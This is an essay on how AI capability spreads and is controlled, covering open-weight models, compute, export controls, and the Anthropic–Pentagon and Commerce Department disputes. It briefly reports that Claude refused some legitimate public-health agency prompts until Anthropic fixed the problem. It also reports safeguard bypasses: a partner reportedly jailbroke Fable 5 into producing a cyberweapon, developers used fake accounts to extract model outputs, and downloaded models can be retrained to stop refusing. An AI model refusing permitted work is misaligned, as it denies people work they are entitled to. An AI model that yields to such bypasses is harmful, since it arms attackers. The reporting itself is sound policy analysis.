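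Epoch AI doubts that all these methods together make up for having a tenth of the leader's compute. It guesses that distillation narrows that gap several-fold, while the other methods help leaders about as much as followers, since leaders also read their rivals' papers and hire from them. That seems right for a developer trying to reach the frontier, but it matters less to someone who wants a good model and doesn't care who trained it.

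The fastest way for a follower to get an AI model is to download one. When a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, anyone can get an exact copy. A thief who steals the weights gets the same thing. Unlike a fighter jet built from stolen plans, the copied model works as well as the original without years of testing. But the download doesn't include the ability to train the next model or the chips to run very many copies of this one.

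Most Chinese developers release their models' weights. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress, describes this as a strategy in which wide adoption leads to improvements, which lead to more adoption. By March 2026, other people had made over 100,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. Alibaba has begun to keep more of its models closed, so the policy could change. Meta, which once called open release the path forward, has also wavered.

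### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI measures how far the best open-weight models trail the best models of any kind using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. It estimates that the gap averaged three months between January 2023 and October 2025, and four months, or 8 points on the index, from January to May 2026.

Four months is a low estimate of how far open models lag behind the frontier. Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up unless the older frontier model is clearly better. When it requires the open model to score higher, the lag rises to six months. Epoch AI also finds that the frontier has gained 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate the 8-point gap equals about seven months of progress. Open models also tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, which suggests that their developers train with the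 public tests in mind. The comparison also leaves out models that leading companies have built but not released.

The delay is longer for some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a delay of six to seven months in hacking and about seven months in understanding photographs of half-built furniture. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the British government's AI institute measured a delay of four to seven months in hacking.

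These delays are shorter than the followers' budgets alone would suggest. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored 148 on the index, close to the 150 of OpenAI's GPT-5 from the previous August. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train and GPT-5 about eleven times as many. If algorithms everywhere improved sixfold a year, progress between the two releases would explain a factor of only about 2.3 of that gap. That leaves a factor of nearly five for copying, Moonshot's own ideas and errors in the estimates. The GPT-5 figure is speculative, so the errors could be large, but the result fits Epoch AI's guess that distillation is worth a several-fold increase in training compute.

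User votes also show a modest gap. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives ratings from a public site where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. In March 2026, Anthropic's best model was rated 1,503, Alibaba's 1,449 and DeepSeek's 1,424. Under the usual rating formula, people would prefer Anthropic's answer to Alibaba's about 58 per cent of the time. But many everyday questions have several good answers, so the votes probably understate the leader's advantage on difficult tasks. Stanford HAI also found that the gap between open and closed models widened again in 2025 after nearly closing the year before.

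A half-year delay can still matter if the capability is dangerous as soon as anyone has it. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu, could exploit flaws in the Firefox browser after its developers had fixed them in the published code but before the fixes reached users. The model produced working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each.

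### The falling price of a given score

Falling prices help followers who buy access to a model or rent machines to run one. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated that the price of achieving a given test score fell five- to tenfold a year. Earlier estimates ranged from about threefold to a thousandfold, depending on the test and the level of performance. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the price was falling 13-fold a year, faster than for any other transformative technology. At that rate, a job that costs $100 today would cost about 59 cents in two years.

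The best open models that fit on an ordinary graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. This is the most extreme form of the access effect, since a follower needs only a home computer to run one.

Falling prices also help the leader, who can do 13 times as much of the same work for the same money. Prices can fall even without technical progress, as when a seller cuts its profit margin to win customers. They are therefore a better guide to what users can afford than to what it costs a rival to build a similar model.

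### American companies and Chinese models

On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two US House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, under the title *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (House Select Committee on China, 2026). They looked most closely at the rental platform Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

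Airbnb runs its own modified versions of Qwen on servers in the United States. These models help the company handle about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts and summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls each day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company has paid the Chinese developers. In Teece's terms, the gains have gone to companies that already had the customers and the data, and the developers have so far received little more than influence.

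The chairmen accept that companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best, and that no American open-weight model matches this combination. But they argue that much of China's progress derives from American models. According to the chairmen, federal investigators found that major Chinese developers used fake accounts and networks of intermediaries to collect those models' outputs. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) calls this "stolen intelligence". Epoch AI's analysis supports the weaker claim that such outputs help considerably but cannot replace a developer's own research and computing.

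The chairmen also warn that it is no longer safe to assume Chinese models are six months behind in hacking. Their evidence is that an American developer found Zhipu's newest model about as good at building attacks as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. That gap is within the range the British institute had already measured, so this is hardly a sudden change, but withholding Mythos Preview protected the public from that level of hacking ability for less than half a year.

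Their main worry is dependence, and they compare the models to the Chinese telecoms equipment that Congress later set aside $5 billion to remove. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model in a larger system could take six months. But telecoms carriers had to buy their equipment from the manufacturer, whereas Airbnb has its own copy of Qwen and could keep using it if relations broke down. The developers' influence comes mostly from their control of future versions. Some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and the Chinese government has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models. If it did, Airbnb could keep its current models but would need another supplier for better ones.

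## The computing power needed to run AI at scale

Airbnb keeps its own copy of Qwen, and anyone else can download one too. But a model on a disk does no work until its owner has chips to run it on, and the supply of chips limits how much of it can run at once:

copies running at once = available inference compute / compute per copy

Suppose each copy of an AI model needs ten chips to run. A company with a million chips can run 100,000 copies, while a university with a thousand chips can run 100. Both can answer any single question equally well, but the company has the equivalent of a large government department's workforce, and the university has that of a small office.

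Ten chips per copy is a simplification. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte at one byte per parameter, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it takes 13 of them just to hold the model. But once the chips have loaded the parameters, they can process many requests together, so a busy operator may need far fewer than ten per copy. If this helps both operators equally, the company still runs a thousand times as many copies.

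Copies also differ in speed. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of very rapid AI progress, projected that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6 per cent of its compute to run about a million copies, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person. Epoch AI accounts for speed by counting tokens rather than copies. In October 2025 it divided the number of tokens that AI models could process in a day by the number a human worker processes while reading, thinking and writing. It estimated that the models were equivalent to about 7 million "digital workers", though only for tasks they could already do.

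The leading developers do not use most of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI thinks much of the rest goes to smaller developers, open-weight models and other kinds of AI, such as image generators and recommendation systems. OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing fast enough that this could change within a few years.

### What large runs achieve

In September 2026 OpenAI used about 10,000 agents at once to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The agents proved that, under the equations of fluid flow, a fluid's speed can grow without limit in a finite time, even if the fluid starts at rest and only a smooth force acts on it. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the agents finished about 88 hours after the first one started. Translating the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check it, took another 17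 hours.

If all 10,000 agents had worked for the full 88 hours, they would have worked 880,000 hours, or about 440 years of full-time human work. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). At $5 million, for example, each agent would have cost less than $6 an hour. The true hourly cost was probably somewhat higher, because many agents joined late.

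Smaller teams of agents have also done substantial work.

| Project | Agents | Time | Reported use or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes equations (OpenAI) | About 10,000 | 88 hours | 130 billion output tokens |
| Euler equations, which leave out viscosity (OpenAI) | Nearly 100 | About 50 hours | Not published separately |
| Computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem (Anthropic) | Dozens | 11 days | About 6 billion output tokens |
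| A compiler for the C programming language (Anthropic) | 16 | Nearly 2,000 sessions | $20,000 |

In the Fermat project, people occasionally commented on priorities but wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the theorem, according to Anthropic. The agents used less than a twentieth as many tokens as those on Navier–Stokes. But mathematicians had proved Fermat's theorem in the 1990s, so the agents were putting a known argument into a form that a computer could check. The compiler described in Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* was also a known kind of program. It has 100,000 lines of code and can build the core of the Linux operating system.

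The Euler result is a better comparison, because it was also new. It took at most about 5,000 agent-hours, under 1 per cent of the upper figure for Navier–Stokes. The university with a thousand chips could have run that many if it had had the model, which OpenAI had not released. It would also have had to choose the right problem. OpenAI tried all the open Millennium problems and a few others, and used more than half of its 300 billion tokens on problems other than Navier–Stokes. When the Euler agents succeeded, OpenAI moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution to work from. An operator with few chips doesn't have the computing power for many failed attempts.

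### More copies or a better model

Extra copies help most when a task allows independent attempts and it is easy to recognise a success. If each copy has a chance q of solving a problem, the chance that at least one of N copies solves it is:

1 − (1 − q)^N

If each copy of a model independently has a one in 10,000 chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one copy solves it is about 1 per cent with a hundred copies and about 63 per cent with 10,000. A better model, whose copies each have a one in 100 chance, reaches about 63 per cent with only a hundred copies. If a model cannot solve the problem at all, running more copies will not help.

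The formula probably overstates the value of running many copies of the same model, because they tend to make the same mistakes. OpenAI encouraged its groups of agents to try different approaches and later passed the most useful findings between them. It also had Lean to check the answer. A company that asks 10,000 copies for a business strategy would have to choose among their answers without a comparable way to check them.

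Extra copies also help little when each step depends on the one before, or when the work has to wait for physical processes. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* predicts that the physical parts of scientific research will have advanced proportionally less than the digital parts by 2030. Even in mathematics, OpenAI evidently wanted a better model as well as 10,000 copies, since it switched its agents to a further-trained version partway through the run.

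Tunguz, a technology investor, interprets OpenAI's figures on its own use of AI as showing that a 40-fold increase in spending on compute produced three times as many hours of work. More than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a person to intervene. Spending can rise because people choose more expensive models, so the figures do not directly measure what extra copies of a model add. But they suggest that supervision can become the bottleneck when there are many copies.

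### Ord's argument about inference

More inference compute can also improve a single answer by letting the model think for longer. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord considers what would happen if developers relied on this instead of ever larger pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. At the time, reports suggested that pre-training far beyond the scale of GPT-4 brought only modest gains. As a rule of thumb, Ord suggests that multiplying inference compute by ten helps about as much as multiplying pre-training compute by five (10^0.7). Replacing a hundredfold increase in pre-training compute would then take about 720 times as much inference compute (10^(2/0.7)). Many techniques for using extra inference compute stop helping well before that.

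Ord's formula for the compute a model uses over its lifetime is approximately:

C = ND + C_post + dNI

The computing power needed to train and run a model depends on its number of parameters, the number of tokens in pre-training, the compute used for later training, the number of questions people ask and the number of tokens per answer. By one estimate, a model like GPT-4 is pre-trained on roughly 10¹³ tokens and uses about 10³ per answer, so the compute used to answer questions exceeds that used for pre-training after about 10¹⁰ questions. If each answer takes a hundred times as many tokens, this happens after only 10⁸ questions.

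If each copy of a model needed 100 times as much computing power to run, the same chips could run only 1 per cent as many copies. The first systems able to do a human's job might cost more than the human, which would give researchers and politicians time to examine them before they changed the economy. Stolen or downloaded weights would be worth less, because whoever had them would still have to pay to run the model, which would be the larger part of the cost. Richer users would get better answers. Laws that apply only above a certain amount of training compute would miss some powerful systems, since a model trained with 10²⁴ operations might, with 10,000 times the inference compute, match one trained with 10²⁷.

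The events of 2026 support parts of this argument. OpenAI spent millions of dollars on one question, which few organisations can do. Training thresholds have also worked badly, since most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below the limit of 10²⁶ operations set by a 2023 American executive order. But Anthropic's Kaplan attributes recent progress mainly to better algorithms, so Ord was right about the thresholds partly for a different reason than the one he gave.

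His prediction that open-weight models would matter less looks wrong so far, given how many American companies use Chinese ones. Falling prices are probably one reason. If the price of a given level of performance falls 13-fold a year, then after about 22 months a company can run 100 times as much inference at that level for the same money.

Ord also considered what would happen if developers used the extra inference during training. In 2017 DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero chose moves by searching through possible continuations, trained itself to predict the moves the search had found, and repeated the process many times. Within three days it could beat an earlier version, which had itself beaten a champion, by 100 games to zero. If the method worked as well for language models, a company could get far ahead without outsiders knowing. OpenAI began training its Navier–Stokes model on 28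 August 2026, and the public learned of its abilities on 8 September because OpenAI chose to announce them.

### From chip design to electricity

Chips are much easier to control than ideas. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments can detect and measure large amounts of compute and exclude people from using them, and that very few companies make the necessary equipment. The lead times below are rough and vary with the size of the project.

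| What AI needs | Who provides it | Time to add capacity | Who can withhold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Mostly Nvidia; also Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei | Two to four years for a new design | The designer; the US government through export licences |
| Fabrication | TSMC makes more than 90% of AI chips | Three to five years for a new plant | TSMC; the Taiwanese and US governments |
| Lithography machines for the most advanced chips | Only ASML, in the Netherlands | A year or more per order; decades for a new maker | ASML; the Dutch and US governments |
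| High-bandwidth memory | Almost entirely SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | Two to three years for a new plant | The three makers; the South Korean and US governments |
| Data centres | A few very large cloud companies and many smaller owners | One to two years, sometimes much less | The owner; local planners; a government that restricts customers |
| Electricity | Many suppliers, but often only one in a given place | Months with on-site generators; years for a large grid connection | Utilities, regulators and local authorities |

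ASML is the hardest of these to replace. It spent about two decades developing machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns on a chip. The Dutch government has never let it sell them to China. The United States also has leverage over ASML, because the machines use a light source developed in California. By the end of 2025 Chinese engineers had reportedly built a prototype of their own, but it had not yet made working chips.

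Refusing to sell a lithography machine affects the supply of chips only years later, and chips that have already left the factory keep running for years for whoever has them. A cloud company, by contrast, can stop a customer's work in minutes. Companies that use AI chips often don't own them, which is why Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) provides separate estimates for users.

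A company can build a data centre quickly if it takes shortcuts. In 2024 Musk's company xAI got its first 100,000 chips running in Memphis in 122 days by using an empty factory and bringing in gas turbines. Most large projects take longer, and a company that has the building and the chips may still have to wait for power.

### Whether incumbents can overtake an inventor

According to a common argument about capital and industry in AI, a small developer that invented a technique requiring fewer chips would not stay ahead for long. Rivals copy new techniques within months, and a technique that saves compute usually achieves even more with extra compute. A data-centre campus that draws one gigawatt, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces, costs around $45 billion including its chips and takes a year or two to build. Even an inventor with a government's money would therefore still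 be building its campus when the incumbents were already using its technique on a larger scale.

Suppose an inventor has 10,000 chips, an incumbent has 500,000, and the inventor's new technique makes each chip ten times as productive. The inventor's chips now do the work of 100,000, a fifth of the incumbent's total. If the incumbent copies the technique after six months, its advantage returns to fifty to one, and the inventor's new data centre may not open for another year.

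A small developer may not be able to find out how good its idea is. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports experiments in which three techniques that work at any scale together cut the compute needed by a factor of about 3.5. The largest advances, above all the transformer, cut it by a factor of 10 to 50, but only at large scale. These larger figures come from published work, because Josephson's team had the resources to test only a model with 165 million parameters. Nearly all of the large gains also trace back to the transformer, and one invention is weak evidence for a general rule. Tom Davidson, who studies how fast AI might improve itself, objects that researchers can often extrapolate from small experiments.

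The transformer's history counts against the argument. Google invented it and had far more computing power than OpenAI, but OpenAI was the first to build a hugely popular product on it. An incumbent has to recognise a good technique as well as copy it, and the Royal Navy did not recognise the value of the aircraft carrier. Copying also helps smaller companies. DeepSeek, for example, followed OpenAI in building reasoning models.

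The Navier–Stokes case fits the argument better. OpenAI started work on 1 September after hearing a rumour about results by Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. The two had solved a version of the Euler problem. Buckmaster says OpenAI adopted their method after hearing of the work, while OpenAI says its researchers and agents had not seen any of it. In either case, OpenAI had thousands of agents available and reached a more famous result only four days after hearing the rumour.

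The argument's main weakness is that an inventor can rent chips instead of building a data centre. Anthropic grew large mainly on rented machines. Renting removes most of the delay, as long as someone is willing and allowed to supply the chips.

### Cutting off rented chips

Until November 2026, Chinese developers could rent Nvidia chips abroad that they were not allowed to import. A US rule restricted this on 19 November. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau said the rule would stop companies from using remote access to get round existing restrictions (BIS, 2026).

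Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a US rule on remote access to advanced chips. Suppliers need a licence to send these chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by spreading the work over several sites. A data centre also needs a licence if it starts serving Chinese customers after the chips arrive. Operators that already served such customers must get a licence within 90 days to continue.

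The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to Radar Digital's *US restrictions delay Z.ai and Moonshot AI models* (2026). At ten chips a copy, that is enough to run 75 copies. The rule also requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States if they file monthly reports. Countries that tolerate evasion could face penalties such as import restrictions, according to Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026).

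Moonshot is a good test of whether such control can limit a capable developer, because it makes some of the best open-weight models and rents much of its compute. The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips* reported that, in the week of the announcement, Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cited unnamed people who said that if Moonshot lost all its overseas compute, it would expect to release major models every twelve months or more instead of every six. Its next one, Kimi K4, might not arrive until the middle of 2027.

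On that schedule, Moonshot's newest model would be a year old when it was replaced. The frontier has recently advanced 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, so the extra six months would leave Moonshot about 7 points further behind just before each release. That would be a serious handicap, but it would not put Moonshot out of business.

This is a forecast, however, published only a week after the rule took effect. American developers had also made distillation harder at around the same time. OpenAI reported that attempts to extract its models' protected reasoning succeeded 54 per cent of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 per cent with GPT-6.2 Astra. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5 partly because of such safeguards. It is therefore hard to tell how much of any delay comes from the loss of chips.

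### Ways around a shortage of chips

Earlier American controls had gaps. In July 2026 a senior White House official, Michael Kratsios, said that Moonshot had acquired servers with banned GB300 chips and used more of them in Thailand, probably to train its models. ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that neither Moonshot nor Nvidia responded to requests for comment. If Kratsios was right, the ban did not stop Moonshot from building a strong model, but the company thought the chips were worth the risk. Moonshot has since looked for computing capacity in Europe, mainly for inference, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*. The new rule covers European data centres too.

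Chinese chips can replace some of the loss. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, puts the performance of two leading Chinese chips, from Huawei and Cambricon, at 55 to 75 per cent below that of the H100, so matching one H100 would take roughly two to four of them. AI developers also have to compete with makers of phone and car chips for the limited capacity of SMIC, China's main advanced chip manufacturer. China rented an estimated 23 per cent of its compute abroad in 2026, and about two-thirds of that demand was in South-East Asia. Losing access to compute in South-East Asia alone would therefore reduce China's total by around 15 per cent, though a company that rents most of its chips could lose a far larger share.

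Better techniques can also reduce the computing power needed. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took about 31 million on more powerful chips. Z.ai says that GLM-5.4, released in November with a base of 750 billion parameters, matches models three to four times as large. Josephson points out that DeepSeek's most valuable techniques work best at large scale, so DeepSeek would probably have gained from more chips too.

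The American government can also change its export rules. In January 2026 it stopped presuming that it would refuse exports to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200 and began reviewing them case by case, Baker McKenzie reported. Control over chips is one of several things the two countries can bargain with. Their trade truce is due to expire on 10 January 2027, and China can respond to chip restrictions by threatening to withhold rare earths and other critical minerals.

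These controls have little effect on someone who needs only a few copies of a model. A small model can run on a home computer, hackers can cheaply attack a browser with an open-weight model, and Carlini's compiler cost about as much as a small car. But an operator that wants to monitor every phone call in a country, or to do the work of a hundred thousand employees, needs far more chips than it can easily hide.

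## Who controls an AI system once it is in use

An operator with enough chips may still need the developer's permission to run a particular model, depending on how the developer makes it available. The maker of a technology can sell it outright, as gunmakers do; keep it on machines it controls and sell access; or publish it for anyone to copy.

| After the handover, can the maker... | Outright sale | Hosted access | Open weights |
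|---|---|---|---|
| see how people use it? | No | Yes, as far as its privacy promises allow | No |
| set conditions? | Only by contract | By contract, and by blocking requests | Only by licence |
| change the product? | No | Yes, for every customer at once | No, because users can ignore a new version |
| withdraw it? | No, though it can refuse parts and ammunition | Yes, within hours | No |

A gunmaker loses almost all control of a gun once it is sold, but the developer of a hosted AI system can refuse any request because every request runs on machines the developer owns or rents. Other hosted services work the same way. In September 2022, Ukraine asked Elon Musk to extend Starlink, his company's satellite internet service, to Crimea because its naval drones needed the network to attack the Russian fleet there. Musk refused.

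Developers can also train some of their conditions into a model. Unlike a rifle, the model can then refuse particular uses. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. But people who download a model can often retrain it to stop refusing. This is one reason Khawam (2026) writes, in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, that developers lose control once they publish the weights.

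Monitoring can drive away a developer's customers. When Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026, it insisted on keeping customers' data for 30 days to catch people who got round the safeguards. Anthropic admitted in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that this policy had real drawbacks. If a developer has close competitors, customers who object to its monitoring can switch to one of them, which limits how closely the developer can watch its customers.

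### Claude in the Iran war

The American military's version of Claude does not fit neatly into any column of the table. Since March 2025 Anthropic has supplied special models, named Claude Gov, through partner companies. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), once the Pentagon has installed a model, Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, and it cannot access, alter or shut down the model. A safeguard gives prompts a risk score, but it cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot read the scores. Anthropic's limits on military use are purely contractual. The arrangement is closer to the sale of a gun than to hosted access, except that Anthropic has trained the model's behaviour beforehand.

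The military used Claude under licence in its operations in Venezuela and Iran, according to Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026). In Iran, Claude reportedly ran inside Maven, a targeting system supplied by the data company Palantir. The Pentagon used Maven to strike 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026). That is an average of one target every 86 seconds, although planners had probably prepared many of them long before. The public evidence does not show whether Claude summarised reports, ranked targets or did other tasks.

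On 28 February, the first day of the war, a missile hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed an estimated 120 children. Early reports summarised in Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic’s battle with the Pentagon* suggested that outdated targeting data may have caused the mistake. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. According to Amnesty International USA, a Senate committee voted to limit the secretary of war's travel funds until he released the investigation. But Newsweek reported that the Pentagon had still not published its findings by 26 November.

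In June Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in a Bloomberg interview that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. He explained that Anthropic did not have access to that information (Manson and Chang, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Doesn’t Know If Claude Used in Iran School Strike*). This agrees with what the court found about Claude Gov. Amodei also said that the strike had not broken Anthropic's rules, because "a human made that final call, not Claude". He could not have checked this himself, so he must have relied on what others told him or on how the military normally approves strikes.

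The remark also shows how little the rule covers. Anthropic forbade lethal autonomous warfare, in which software attacks without a person deciding, but not software that helps a person choose among a thousand targets in a day, even if some of its data are out of date.

### The Pentagon's terms and Anthropic's

Anthropic and the Pentagon had been arguing about permitted uses since the autumn of 2025. The Pentagon wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic had already loosened its rules for the military, for example by allowing offensive cyber operations, but it refused to give up two restrictions, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

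Anthropic argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. It also argued that existing law did not anticipate how much surveillance AI makes possible, so a lawful use could still be dangerous. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in either forbidden use. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, noted that mass surveillance of Americans is already illegal (Fortune, 2026). The Pentagon objected to a private company setting limits beyond those in the law. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic had proposed that officers call the company in real time if they needed an exception. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad,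 which media reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use. Michael feared that Anthropic might disable its software in the middle of a war.

On 24 February the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept. He threatened to declare the company a "supply chain risk", which would exclude it from military systems, or to invoke the Defense Production Act, which he said could compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both dangerous and indispensable. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that he would declare the company a supply chain risk.

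Both men gave the military up to six months to replace Claude. The war began the day after their announcements, so the Pentagon fought it with software from a company it had just called a security risk. In Emerson's terms, the Pentagon depended on Anthropic in the short run because it could not replace Claude immediately, but it had alternatives in the longer run. OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the break.

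Google, OpenAI and Musk's xAI, which already had Pentagon contracts, did not join Anthropic in refusing. Some employees of Google and OpenAI, acting in a personal capacity, filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

Two courts have since ruled on the exclusion, under different laws. In August the California district court set aside one designation. It found that the government had punished Anthropic mainly for criticising it in public, and that officials' conduct did not fit a genuine fear of sabotage. For example, Michael wrote to Amodei about a contract on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, saying "we are very close here".

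In September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a second designation, made under a broader 2018 law on the security of government purchases. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion at length. Anthropic had argued that it has no remote kill switch. The majority answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using AI systems "trapped in amber". Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law concerned sabotage and deception, not a contractor's open insistence on its terms. She also thought the next supplier would now have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

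The two courts' descriptions of Anthropic's power are compatible. Anthropic has no control over the copy that the Pentagon is running, but it decides how the next version will behave and whether to offer it. Unlike the hypothetical inventor's powder, an old model keeps working, but the field moves so quickly that it soon falls behind. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before they approve it, which limits what Anthropic could hide in one. But the majority's argument would apply to any developer that trains its own models, so it does not explain why Anthropic was riskier than OpenAI; the difference between the two was that Anthropic had refused the terms.

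Anthropic told the California court that the government's measures could cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026, though its total revenue has grown very quickly. An injunction in March suspended the broadest measures, including a ban on defence contractors doing any business with Anthropic, so we don't know how much damage the full set would have done. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November.

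### The order of 12 June

The government had much more control over Anthropic's hosted models. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic by letter to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone. Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had been able to use one of them.

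The Commerce Department was probably relying on export control law, which lets it require a licence before anyone sends certain goods, software or technology abroad. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains two instruments that made this law unusually quick and broad:

- *Deemed exports.* Releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country.
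- *"Is informed" letters.* The department can write to a single company and impose a licence requirement at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally requires. It had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

It is doubtful that using a hosted model counts as an export, because the weights stay on the developer's servers and the foreign customer receives only answers. Export rules have not traditionally covered foreigners who use American software over the internet, and in January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the rules to remote access. The government has a better argument that particular answers, such as working code for a cyberattack, are exports, because the rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items. That argument would justify banning the whole model only if Anthropic's filters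 could not stop such answers.

David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had shown how to bypass Fable's safeguards and make a working cyberweapon. He said that the government asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Anthropic said the technique had revealed only a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. The partner was reportedly Amazon. If so, one of Anthropic's main suppliers influenced, without using votes or contracts, what the company could sell.

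The US government soon reversed course, letting Anthropic bring back Mythos 5 with restricted access on 26 June and lifting the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 four days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July. But the Commerce Department reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances change or if Anthropic breaks its commitments. The law firm Spencer Fane points out that the department's letter set no criteria for reimposing them.

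The Commerce Department could withdraw Fable 5 by sending Anthropic a letter because every copy that customers used ran on machines that Anthropic controlled. A similar letter to a gunmaker would not have disabled the guns already sold. Hosted access therefore gives the developer, and any government that can command the developer, more control over customers.

### GPT-5.6 and the voluntary framework

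Two weeks after the order to Anthropic, the government affected a release without issuing an order. OpenAI had planned a general release of its new GPT-5.6 models, but on 26 June it offered them only to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news" and said that the government had requested it. According to RANE (2026), OpenAI added that such a process should not become the long-term default. On 8 July, twelve days after the preview began, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

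No licensing law backed this request. On 2 June Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which calls for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create a mandatory licence. Just Security argues that the president could not have created one unless an existing statute or a new law authorised it.

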